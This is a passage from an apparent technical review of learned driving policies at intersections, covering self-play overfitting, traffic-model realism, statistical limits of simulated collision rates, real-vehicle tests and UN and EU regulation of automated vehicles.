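The fallback prevented all collisions in the 100 test episodes with familiar speeds. In one of these episodes, the policy without the check braked too late, and the disagreement rose sharply as it did so. With faster cars, the fallback prevented most collisions. The policy also used the fallback more often as the speed increased, as it should if the disagreement is a useful warning.

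Speed is probably one of the easier changes to detect, because it is part of the observation, and a car at 20 m/s produces a reading that the networks have never received. The check is much less suited to drivers who at first behave like those in training and then do something new. Drivers in the 2020 simulator who brake for the intersection always stop, so all ten networks can learn that it is safe to pass in front of a braking car. If Tram's cautious driver were added to this simulator, its first two seconds of braking would look ordinary, and all ten networks could wrongly agree on crossing. Hoel and colleagues tested only changes in speed, so their results don't show how often this would happen.

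The warning must also come early enough, because an ego vehicle travelling at 10 m/s cannot stop before the conflict zone once it is less than half a second away, even with emergency braking. The limit of 0.2 came from inspecting test results, so a different simulator would need a new one. Hoel and colleagues leave a more systematic choice to future work. They also suggest using the disagreement during development to find situations that the training traffic should include more often.

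### Policies trained against copies of themselves

Distelzweig and colleagues built the benchmark BehaviorBench to test how a policy trained through self-play handles other traffic. It takes 2,000 starting situations from real recordings, half selected for a high degree of interaction and half at random. One planner controls the ego vehicle, and one of several traffic models controls the other cars.

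The planner scores zero for a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal in time. Otherwise the score depends on comfort and on how well the car keeps to its lane. This table gives the average scores out of 100 on the interactive scenes. PDM, the rule-based planner, compares 15 plans based on the IDM and follows the best. SMART is a traffic model trained to imitate recorded drivers.

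| Other cars | Self-play planner | Rule-based planner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 59.5 | 29.2 |
| SMART | 47.2 | 30.4 |
| Aggressive style | 46.5 | 20.8 |
| IDM | 45.1 | 24.1 |
| Normal style | 42.6 | 14.0 |
| Cautious style | 40.1 | 8.4 |
| Replayed humans | 37.1 | 20.7 |

The self-play planner scored highest among self-play cars and lowest among replayed human drivers. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that it had overfitted, meaning it had learned behavior that works only with the drivers it trained with. The scores alone are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because part of the difference comes from how easy each kind of traffic is to drive in. When IDM cars replaced the self-play cars, the score of the rule-based planner, which had never trained with any of these drivers, also dropped by 18 percent, compared with 24 percent for the self-play planner.

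Collisions give clearer evidence. In a breakdown of one training run, the self-play planner caused a collision in 0.5 percent of interactive scenes with other self-play cars, 4.0 percent with IDM cars and 21.2 percent with replayed human drivers. The rule-based planner's rates were 0.9, 1.7 and 3.1 percent, respectively.

One likely reason is that two copies of a policy can both act to avoid a collision. If one moves into a narrow gap, the other has learned to make room. An IDM car reacts only to what is ahead in its lane, so it may brake too late. A replayed car is the extreme form of a take-way driver, because it repeats its recorded movement wherever the ego vehicle goes. A real person would have braked in some of those collisions, so the rate of 21.2 percent is not an estimate of how often the policy would hit real drivers.

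More training of the same kind didn't solve the problem. Distelzweig and colleagues trained a policy for 100 billion steps, counting each car separately, or about 317 years of driving. In tests at intervals during training, its collision rate with cars driven by the same policy stayed near zero, while its rate with IDM cars was about ten times higher and showed no steady decline. A more detailed reward, with terms for comfort and lane keeping, widened the gap.

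Sisask and colleagues found similar problems in their own self-play policies. In tests with IDM traffic, the better of their two policies collided in 2.20 percent of scenes. They examined 56 failures of all kinds, and in 14 percent of them the ego vehicle hit a car that had braked in front of it or come from the side. In another 11 percent, it moved into another car's lane and that car hit it. In the CARLA simulator, it sometimes pulled out to pass a car and met oncoming traffic. Both vehicles braked in time, but neither made room for the other, so they stayed there. Sisask and colleagues say their policies did poorly partly because they relied too much on other drivers to cooperate.

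Other tests have been more favourable to self-play. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) tests self-play policies with replayed human traffic and with policies from separate training runs. The improvements from its method persisted in both, so they did not depend on conventions developed within a single run. *DriveZero* (2026) compares a policy trained among replayed and IDM cars with versions that also trained among copies of themselves. Average results over six evaluations were comparable, with no consistent advantage for self-play.

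### Why cautious traffic is harder

It might seem that cautious drivers would make a planner's task easier. In BehaviorBench, all five planners scored lower among cautious drivers than among aggressive ones, on both the interactive and the random scenes. These are the outcomes on the interactive scenes:

| Planner | Goal reached, aggressive traffic | Goal reached, cautious traffic | Collisions, aggressive traffic | Collisions, cautious traffic |
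|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 79.3% | 69.6% | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| Rule-based (PDM) | 21.3% | 8.7% | 3.4% | 6.9% |
| IDM | 11.4% | 5.5% | 6.9% | 11.1% |
| SMART | 28.7% | 12.0% | 17.9% | 35.7% |
| PDM and self-play combined | 73.9% | 60.1% | 1.9% | 3.6% |

The main reason is that these drivers slow the cars behind them by driving at no more than 10 m/s, leaving large gaps and waiting a long time at intersections. Each episode lasts about nine seconds, and the goal is a place that the recorded human driver reached in that time. A human who averaged 12 m/s would have covered 109 metres, but a car stuck behind someone driving at 10 m/s covers only 91. The rule-based planner is affected most because it can't change lanes.

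Collisions also increase, since a planner that expects the car ahead to keep moving may hit it if it stops. BehaviorBench counts such collisions as the ego vehicle's fault. SMART, used as a planner, caused collisions in more than a third of the scenes with cautious traffic. It had learned from recordings of ordinary drivers, and Distelzweig and colleagues suggest that it misjudges cars that yield.

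Tram's cautious driver is cautious in a different sense, but both kinds show that a driver who brakes more isn't necessarily easier to share a road with. Testing a policy only against aggressive drivers could therefore overstate how well it performs.

BehaviorBench also covers much more than intersections, with interactive scenes that include merging, blocked lanes and dense traffic. Its simulator has no traffic lights or stop signs, so it removes cars once they reach their goals to reduce conflicts. Its collision rates therefore can't be used as estimates for unsignalized crossings, but they show how strongly a result can depend on the traffic model.

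### Which traffic model is closest to real driving?

If a policy does well with one traffic model and badly with another, it matters which model is more realistic. Distelzweig and colleagues measured realism with the 2024 metrics of the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a competition for traffic simulators. Each model controlled all the cars in a scene for 32 runs, and the metrics compared the cars' movements, distances from each other and positions on the road with those in the recordings.

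| Traffic model | Realism score | Average distance from recorded positions |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded driving | 0.80 | 0 m |
| SMART | 0.74 | 3.7 m |
| Normal style | 0.69 | 6.0 m |
| Aggressive style | 0.68 | 5.4 m |
| Cautious style | 0.68 | 14.1 m |
| IDM | 0.67 | 7.4 m |
| Self-play policy | 0.64 | 6.5 m |
| Random actions | 0.41 | 34.0 m |

These scores are for the interactive scenes, where random actions earn 0.41 and the recordings themselves earn 0.80, so the useful range is fairly narrow. SMART covers about 85 percent of that range and the IDM about 67 percent. The self-play policy was the least realistic of the trained or rule-based models, so its near-perfect safety record among other self-play drivers is weak evidence of how safely it would drive among people.

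The score hardly distinguishes one driving style from another. Aggressive and cautious drivers both score 0.68, although the cautious ones end up much farther from where the recorded cars were. The cautious drivers lose points for their speeds but gain some for avoiding collisions and close approaches. A researcher using this score alone would have little reason to choose one of these styles over the other, but the choice would change the rule-based planner's result from 20.8 to 8.4.

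Poor results with IDM traffic may sometimes be due to flaws in the IDM. *nuPlan-R* (2025) describes a version of the nuPlan driving benchmark in which a learned model controls the traffic instead of the IDM. In the randomly selected scenes, replayed human driving scored 75.9 out of 100 among IDM cars and 94.3 among the learned ones. The score of a planner that imitates people rose from 83.2 to 88.5, while the IDM planner's score fell slightly, from 72.4 to 70.8. People drove these routes successfully in real traffic, so their low score with IDM cars suggests that those cars responded in ways the real drivers around them did not.

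Some policies are less sensitive than others to changes in how other cars drive. *CaRL* (2025) reports a reinforcement learning planner that scored 91.3 on nuPlan with replayed traffic and 90.6 with IDM cars, while an imitation planner fell from 90 to 83. The imitation planner had learned from recordings, in which other cars never respond to its actions. Overfitting to the training traffic is therefore a problem for imitation as well as for reinforcement learning.

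### Training with more styles

One response is to train with more kinds of driver, as GigaFlow does by randomizing reward weights. In the same IDM test, the GigaFlow policy collided in 0.43 percent of scenes, compared with 2.20 percent for Sisask and colleagues' better policy. Sisask and colleagues also randomized the weights, so variety alone doesn't explain the difference. GigaFlow's network had about ten times as many parameters and was trained on more than 150 times as much driving experience.

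Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CounterPlay*, tested a policy with varied reward weights on all eight traffic settings in BehaviorBench, after 100 billion training steps. It scored 68.5 among aggressive drivers but only 49.0 with IDM cars and 49.4 with cautious ones. Unlike the earlier self-play planner, it failed mainly by being too hesitant. It ran out of time in 23.1 percent of the interactive tests and caused a collision in 3.8 percent.

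Another billion steps of the same training raised the average score only from 58.5 to 58.7. Wei and colleagues did better by using those steps to revisit failures. Their program returns to a moment before a failure, when the policy's predicted outcome was still fairly good, and tries again in five styles from cautious to aggressive. It accepts a new attempt only if the ego vehicle reaches the goal and the attempt causes no new or earlier accident for any other car. The attempt must then succeed a second time with different random choices. The policy then learns to drive that way under its normal settings.

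This raised the average score to 66.6, with 59.7 in IDM traffic and 56.7 in cautious traffic. The benefit came mostly from turning timeouts into successful drives, which happened for 45.9 percent of them, compared with 4.9 percent after additional ordinary training. Collisions fell from 3.75 to 2.57 percent, but additional ordinary training reduced them more, to 2.17 percent. Making the original policy more aggressive would also have raised its score, to 69.9, but with more collisions.

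The new attempts all took place in self-play traffic, so the policy's improvement with IDM cars and replayed humans suggests that it learned something useful beyond that traffic. It still scored 17 points lower with IDM cars than with aggressive ones.

### Combining learning with rules

Distelzweig and colleagues tried a simpler solution, using the self-play policy only when the rule-based planner, PDM, had no acceptable plan. At each step, PDM scores its 15 plans. If every plan would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress, the program simulates the self-play policy's eight highest-rated actions for one second each, assuming that the other cars keep their current velocity, and chooses the best.

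On the interactive scenes, the combination scored 57.1 with IDM cars and 52.4 with replayed humans, while self-play alone scored 45.1 and 37.1. In one run, it reduced collisions from 4.0 to 0.8 percent with IDM cars and from 21.2 to 11.5 percent with replayed humans. The combination needed no further training, and its rules handle comfort and lane keeping, which the self-play policy's simple reward left out.

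The combination's score still depends on how the other cars drive. It scored 74.0 among self-play cars but 39.1 among cautious drivers, slightly below the 40.1 for self-play alone. Its forecasts assume that other drivers won't respond. Simulating the actions for much longer than a second lowered its scores on the interactive scenes, probably because this assumption made it too conservative.

### Learning which drivers are present

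A policy could also adapt after it arrives somewhere new. An early study, *Analyzing Knowledge Transfer in Deep Q-Networks for Autonomously Handling Multiple Intersections* (Isele, Cosgun and Fujimura, 2017), tested trained networks at different types of intersection while keeping the drivers the same. Without further training, a network trained to go straight across collided in 2.3 percent of attempts on its own task but in 37.4 percent at a six-lane crossing, compared with 21.4 percent for a network trained at that crossing. Further training on a new intersection usually worked better than starting from scratch, but the network then lost some of its skill at the old one.

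Tram describes a method that keeps the old knowledge and estimates how much of it applies. It comes from *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild with Maximum Likelihood-based Model Transfer* (2023), which he co-wrote. His example is a company that has models of driving in the United States and Britain and wants to operate in India. The method treats the unknown environment as a weighted mixture of the known models $\mu_i$:

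$$\hat\mu = \sum_i w_i\,\mu_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

It chooses the weights $w_i$ that make the observations so far most probable, plans the best policy for that mixture, then collects more observations and repeats.

Suppose 25 percent of drivers stop for the ego vehicle in one known city and 75 percent in another. If 60 of the first 100 drivers stop in a new city, the best weights are 0.3 for the first city's model and 0.7 for the second's. If 90 of them stop, no mixture matches that rate, and the closest option is the second city's model alone. The paper also covers environments slightly outside the range of the known models. But if none of the known models lets a car overtake, every mixture gives overtaking a probability of zero, and reweighting the models can't prepare the policy for it.

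In Tram's thesis, the results for this method come from standard control problems, such as moving a jointed mechanism towards a target when the stiffness of its joints is unknown. The method learned faster than the alternatives on these problems, but the results don't show whether it can identify a mix of drivers from a few minutes of traffic.

Tram suggests combining it with the ensemble check. When the networks disagree, the car could switch to a better-fitting model instead of braking. This would work only for changes the check detects, so a driver who brakes in a familiar way and then accelerates might not trigger the switch in time.

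## What does a simulated collision rate say about a real road?

A simulated collision rate is the share of test episodes that end in a crash. It depends on the policy, but also on which drivers the policy encounters and what the researchers count as a collision. A test with few episodes gives only a rough estimate of the rate.

### The same policy with a different mix of drivers

Suppose a policy collides in 4 percent of its encounters with take-way drivers, 0.2 percent with give-way drivers and 1 percent with cautious drivers. If $r_i$ is the collision rate for type $i$ and $w_i$ the share of drivers of that type, the overall rate is

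$$R = \sum_i w_i\, r_i$$

| Take way | Give way | Cautious | Overall collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| one third | one third | one third | 1.7% |
| 70% | 20% | 10% | 2.9% |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.7% |

The policy drives the same way in all three rows. An overall collision rate therefore means little without the mix of driver types, and the rates Tram gives for the 2018 and 2019 policies combine all three types. If researchers reported a rate for each type, readers could calculate an overall rate for a particular place by weighting those rates by the frequencies measured there. At the two Belgian intersections described earlier, drivers violated the right of way in 8 and 27 percent of encounters. If every violator counts as a take-way driver and everyone else as a give-way driver, the invented policy would collide in 0.5 percent of encounters at the first intersection and 1.2 percent at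 the second.

Reweighting also lets researchers oversample dangerous drivers in a test and correct for it afterwards. If take-way drivers make up 5 percent of traffic but half of the test, each collision with one counts as 0.05/0.5, or a tenth of a collision. This is a simple case of importance sampling. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to estimate crash rates in traffic deliberately made more hostile than normal.

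A common type of driver can account for many collisions even when each driver poses little risk. If 5 percent of drivers were take-way and 95 percent were give-way, the give-way drivers would be involved in almost half of the invented policy's collisions. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite a finding that more than 90 percent of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

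Reweighting corrects how often each type of driver appears, but not how it drives. If real take-way drivers are faster than the simulated ones, the 4 percent collision rate is wrong at any weight. The simulator has no drivers who start to go and then give way, so it gives no collision rate for them. The rates for each type can also change with the mix of types when several cars share a lane, because a take-way driver is harder to recognize behind a cautious one.

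A real road also differs from the simulation in how often the ego vehicle meets another car. In every episode of Tram's belief-state tests, at least one car was due to reach the intersection at the same time as the ego vehicle, and with his safest method the ego vehicle collided in 1.35 percent of episodes. If only one real crossing in twenty involved such a car and the others had no collisions, the collision rate would be about 0.07 percent per crossing.

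### How much a few hundred episodes can show

A test without collisions doesn't prove that the collision rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$ and the episodes are independent, the chance of seeing no collision in $n$ episodes is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate still plausible at 95 percent confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last column of this table gives the true rates that are compatible with each result at that confidence level:

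| Collisions | Episodes | Compatible rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 to 3.0% |
| 0 | 300 | 0 to 1.0% |
| 3 | 300 | 0.2 to 2.9% |
| 5 | 300 | 0.5 to 3.8% |
| 27 | 2,000 | 0.9 to 2.0% |

The 2018 collision rates, 0.85 percent with memory and 1.75 percent without, are close to three and five collisions in 300 episodes. The ranges for those two results overlap so much that a single test couldn't show which policy was safer. Neither rate is a whole number of collisions in 300 episodes, so the researchers probably averaged several tests, which would narrow the ranges. They would need about 2,500 episodes for each policy to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of this size.

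In 2020, Hoel and colleagues had no collisions in 100 episodes with their emergency fallback, but a true collision rate of up to 3 percent is compatible with that result. They trained each method five times with different random seeds. Tram notes that the test episodes stayed the same, so the repeats show how much the training varies but add no new encounters.

Reporting collision rates by driver type makes each rate less certain, because it is based on fewer episodes. If a researcher divides 300 episodes equally among three types and sees no collisions in the 100 with take-way drivers, the true collision rate with those drivers could still be 3 percent.

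Human drivers crash too rarely for any of these tests to show that a policy is as safe as they are. Michigan drivers have about three crashes per million miles, according to the companion paper, Liu, Wang and colleagues' *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026). If there were five intersections per mile and every crash happened at one of them, a human driver would crash once in about 1.7 million crossings. Showing that a policy is at least as safe would then take about 5 million crossings without a collision.

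### What counts as a collision

Tram acknowledges that a collision rate of 1 to 3 percent "may seem high" for a self-driving car. Some of his results are above this range, such as 8.3 percent for the sliding-mode controller with two crossing points. He suggests treating these collisions as cases where a separate collision-avoidance system would intervene, for example by emergency braking. In his proposed design, one module limits the actions the policy may choose and another can override it in an emergency, so the policy is mainly responsible for comfort. Guaranteeing safety is outside the scope of his thesis.

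This reading holds only if the simulator records the event while there is still time to act. By the time two simulated cars overlap, it is too late to brake. Tram says the simulation would need larger cars or a new definition of the collision state. At 10 m/s, with emergency braking of 10 m/s² and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the ego vehicle needs 7 metres to stop. The simulator should therefore count an intervention whenever the ego vehicle is 7 metres from the conflict zone and still on course for a collision.

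That would also change the rate. In the earlier encounter, the ego vehicle crossed 0.4 seconds ahead of the steady cautious driver, which counted as a success, but an emergency system that required 0.5 seconds of clearance would have braked. Interventions would probably outnumber the collisions now reported, but nobody can work out how many there would be from the collision rate alone.

An emergency braking system would not prevent every collision. If a waiting driver pulls out when the ego vehicle is 5 metres away, braking cannot prevent a crash. Once the ego vehicle is inside the conflict zone, braking may leave it in the other car's path. If the emergency system relies on the same sensors as the policy, it may miss the same car.

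The more often the policy needs rescuing, the more reliable the system has to be. If the policy needs rescuing in 1 percent of crossings, the system can fail at most once in about 17,000 rescues to match the rough human rate above. Demonstrating this would take about 50,000 rescues without a failure. The 100 episodes from 2020 are encouraging, but far too few to show that the system is this reliable.

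Frequent rescues create a risk even when they succeed. A car that made ten such crossings a day would brake hard every three to ten days, and Liu, Wang and colleagues point out that hard braking can cause a rear-end collision with the vehicle behind. Tram's simulator can't reproduce these collisions because all the other cars are on the crossing road. The policy would also need to be tested together with the emergency system, since after each rescue it has to continue from a situation it may never have encountered in training.

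Tram suggests that the decision-making part might need only ordinary quality management under ISO 26262, the main standard for functional safety in road vehicles. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but a policy can mistake a take-way driver for a give-way driver while every component works as designed. ISO 21448 covers hazards of that kind. A low risk classification under ISO 26262 therefore wouldn't show whether the policy misjudges drivers too often.

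### From simulated to recorded traffic

Tram tested his methods only in simulation. Other researchers have tried similar policies on recordings of real traffic, starting with Isele and Cosgun's *Transferring Autonomous Driving Knowledge on Simulated and Real Intersections* (2017). They recorded traffic with the laser sensors of a self-driving car at a T-junction in Mountain View, California. A person in the car noted when a left turn would have been safe. The DQN then chose when to go, and each attempt counted as a success or a collision based on the person's label.

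The training recording lasted about a minute and contained about 20 cars. A network trained first in simulation reached 90 percent success on it in roughly half as many steps as one that started from scratch. On a second recording from the same junction, success levelled off at 80 percent. The remaining failure rate of around 20 percent is far above the rates usual in simulated tests. Isele and Cosgun blame overfitting, which is unsurprising with so few cars, and call the results preliminary.

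A larger test had a much better result. The policy in *End-to-End Intersection Handling using Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* was trained in a simulator where copies of it drove all the cars. The researchers then tested it among recorded vehicles from the inD dataset, at four real intersections absent from its training. It succeeded in more than 99 percent of 2,702 episodes. It never ran out of time or left its path, so the failures, at most 27, must have been collisions.

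The recorded traffic had a real mix of drivers, but the vehicles could not respond to the car controlled by the policy, so that car always had to yield. Real drivers might have braked for it, or pulled out when they saw it slow down. The researchers also made the task easier by starting the car in the least busy lane and leaving out pedestrians and cyclists. They advise always combining the policy with separate safety systems.

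### Learned policies on real vehicles

*Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025) reports the hardware test closest to the Gothenburg studies. A learned policy had to turn left at an unsignalized intersection while another vehicle either yielded or kept going. If the other vehicle slowed down, the policy inferred that it was yielding and went first. Otherwise, the policy waited for the other vehicle to pass. The test consisted of a few demonstrations in which a motion-tracking system supplied the vehicles' positions. They show that the behaviour is possible outside a simulator, but they give no collision rate and don't show what the policy would do if a driver slowed down and then sped up again.

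*MILER* (2026) describes a policy trained in simulation that drove two real vehicles around a 3-kilometre track at up to 33.6 km/h. The vehicle tested in dry daylight completed all three laps. The other, tested on a rainy evening, stopped during its last lap because its obstacle prediction was too conservative. The policy handled different vehicles and weather, but the test didn't involve negotiating with drivers at an intersection.

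Even in simulation, changing what a policy observes can change its collision rate. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) describes a training run in which a simulated car's view of its surroundings switched from perfect to degraded, and its collision rate fell from 85–95 percent to 31–48 percent. The rate fell mainly because the car drove much more cautiously and covered far less distance, so the drop does not mean that it handled traffic better.

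A policy can also be trained on the road from the start. In *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), a person took over whenever a real vehicle's policy made a serious mistake. After 80,000 steps, the vehicle could complete its training route alone, and it then handled a busy intersection on a second route. Training this way avoids unrealistic simulated drivers, but a supervised car meets dangerous drivers only as often as they appear in traffic.

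### Grading the car's own responses

In their October 2026 assessment, Liu, Wang and colleagues use words like "aggressive" and "conservative" to describe the car under test, not the drivers around it. They tested Autoware, an open-source self-driving system, on 14 skills such as turning left across traffic and responding to a car that turns in front of it. Autoware fails a skill if any run ends in a collision. They also grade the car's behaviour before and after the other road user crosses its path, on a five-step scale from aggressive to ultra-conservative. For example, entering the conflict area less than a second after a pedestrian has left it counts as aggressive.

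Autoware passed 6 of the 14 tests. When it had to turn left across traffic, its behaviour before the crossing was ultra-conservative in 66 percent of runs, but it still collided in 2.6 percent. When another car turned left in front of it, it collided in 56 percent. Driving cautiously did not guarantee a safe crossing. The grades also show unnecessary waiting, which a collision rate does not measure.

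The test cases come from real driving. For cut-ins, the researchers extracted 11,701 examples from recordings and rated each test by how hard the car would have to brake. A high-risk test requires harder braking than human drivers used in about 99 percent of the examples. Researchers could grade tests with cautious drivers similarly, by how late and how quickly the driver speeds up again.

A second test has Autoware drive whole laps of a course in simulated city traffic. The researchers first checked the simulated drivers by letting them drive among themselves. The drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records, and the types of crash were similar. The Gothenburg drivers have had no comparable check. A realistic crash rate among simulated humans doesn't prove that they would respond realistically to a self-driving car that behaves unlike a person.

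Over about 3,500 laps, Autoware crashed an estimated 3,010 times per million miles, around a thousand times the human rate. One cause was that, when Autoware had the right of way, it didn't respond to an aggressive "take-way" driver until that driver had entered its path, which led to several crashes at roundabouts. In another case, it stopped in the middle of an intersection for a car facing a red light because it predicted that the car would keep its current speed. Tram and colleagues' 2019 planner made the same crude assumption about other cars.

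The researchers also ran Autoware in a real car on a test track, with virtual traffic around it. In one run, a virtual car ran a red light, and Autoware braked but still hit it, a failure that an emergency system would have to prevent. They also tested a Tesla in ten cases with dummies on moving platforms, and it passed all ten. Even if those cases had been a random sample, a failure rate of up to 26 percent would still be plausible, but the researchers only aimed to show that such tests are feasible.

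In both the simulation and the track test, Autoware received the exact positions of other road users instead of detecting them. Liu, Wang and colleagues name unrealistic sensor data and unrealistic human behaviour as the two main sources of the gap between simulation and reality.

### What regulators ask of a simulator

Regulators accept simulation as evidence but expect manufacturers to justify it. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). The rules require credible testing and structured evidence that a system poses no unreasonable risk (Xinhua, *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role*, 2026). A UN official told Xinhua that the United States, China and the European Union were among the markets that had endorsed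 them.

A companion regulation, No. 185, covers the approval of individual vehicle types. The draft will count as adopted unless there are objections within six months (United Nations, 2026). It reached the Secretary-General on 28 July, so the period runs until at least late January 2027.

The global rules combine simulation with track and road tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary on a website that follows vehicle regulation. The manufacturer must also present a safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe enough, and monitor its vehicles after they go on sale. Meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs show that the drafters relied more on these measures than on fixed pass marks. The rules therefore set no single collision rate that a policy must achieve in simulation.

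An amendment proposed in June 2026, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to document what each simulation tool covers and its limits. For Tram's simulator, the limits would include fixed paths, no traffic behind the ego vehicle and drivers who don't change their intentions in response to it. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* interprets Regulation 185 as also requiring evidence that the tests cover enough scenarios, though the company sells software for producing that evidence.

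The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, require manufacturers to support their assumptions with evidence such as traffic data, accident records and evaluations of realistic driving behaviour. For critical scenarios, the values they test "shouldn't be limited to values already observed". A manufacturer that used Tram's cautious driver would have to justify the two-second delay with data. If recorded drivers sped up again after one to four seconds, the manufacturer should also test delays outside that range.

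ISO 34502 provides a framework for this kind of scenario-based testing, and UL 4600 provides a method for assessing the whole safety case. Liu, Wang and colleagues argue that existing standards focus too much on the vehicle's functions and too little on how it interacts with traffic. They want assessors to estimate an overall crash rate as well as check predetermined scenarios.

Some official tests do include another driver who claims the right of way. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* lifted the limit of 1,500 vehicles per type per year for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at up to 30 km/h. In one of the required tests, another vehicle reaches a junction at about the same time as the automated car and is ready to claim the right of way. Tram's belief-state experiments used the same kind of encounter, but his policy also had to work out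 whether the other driver would yield.
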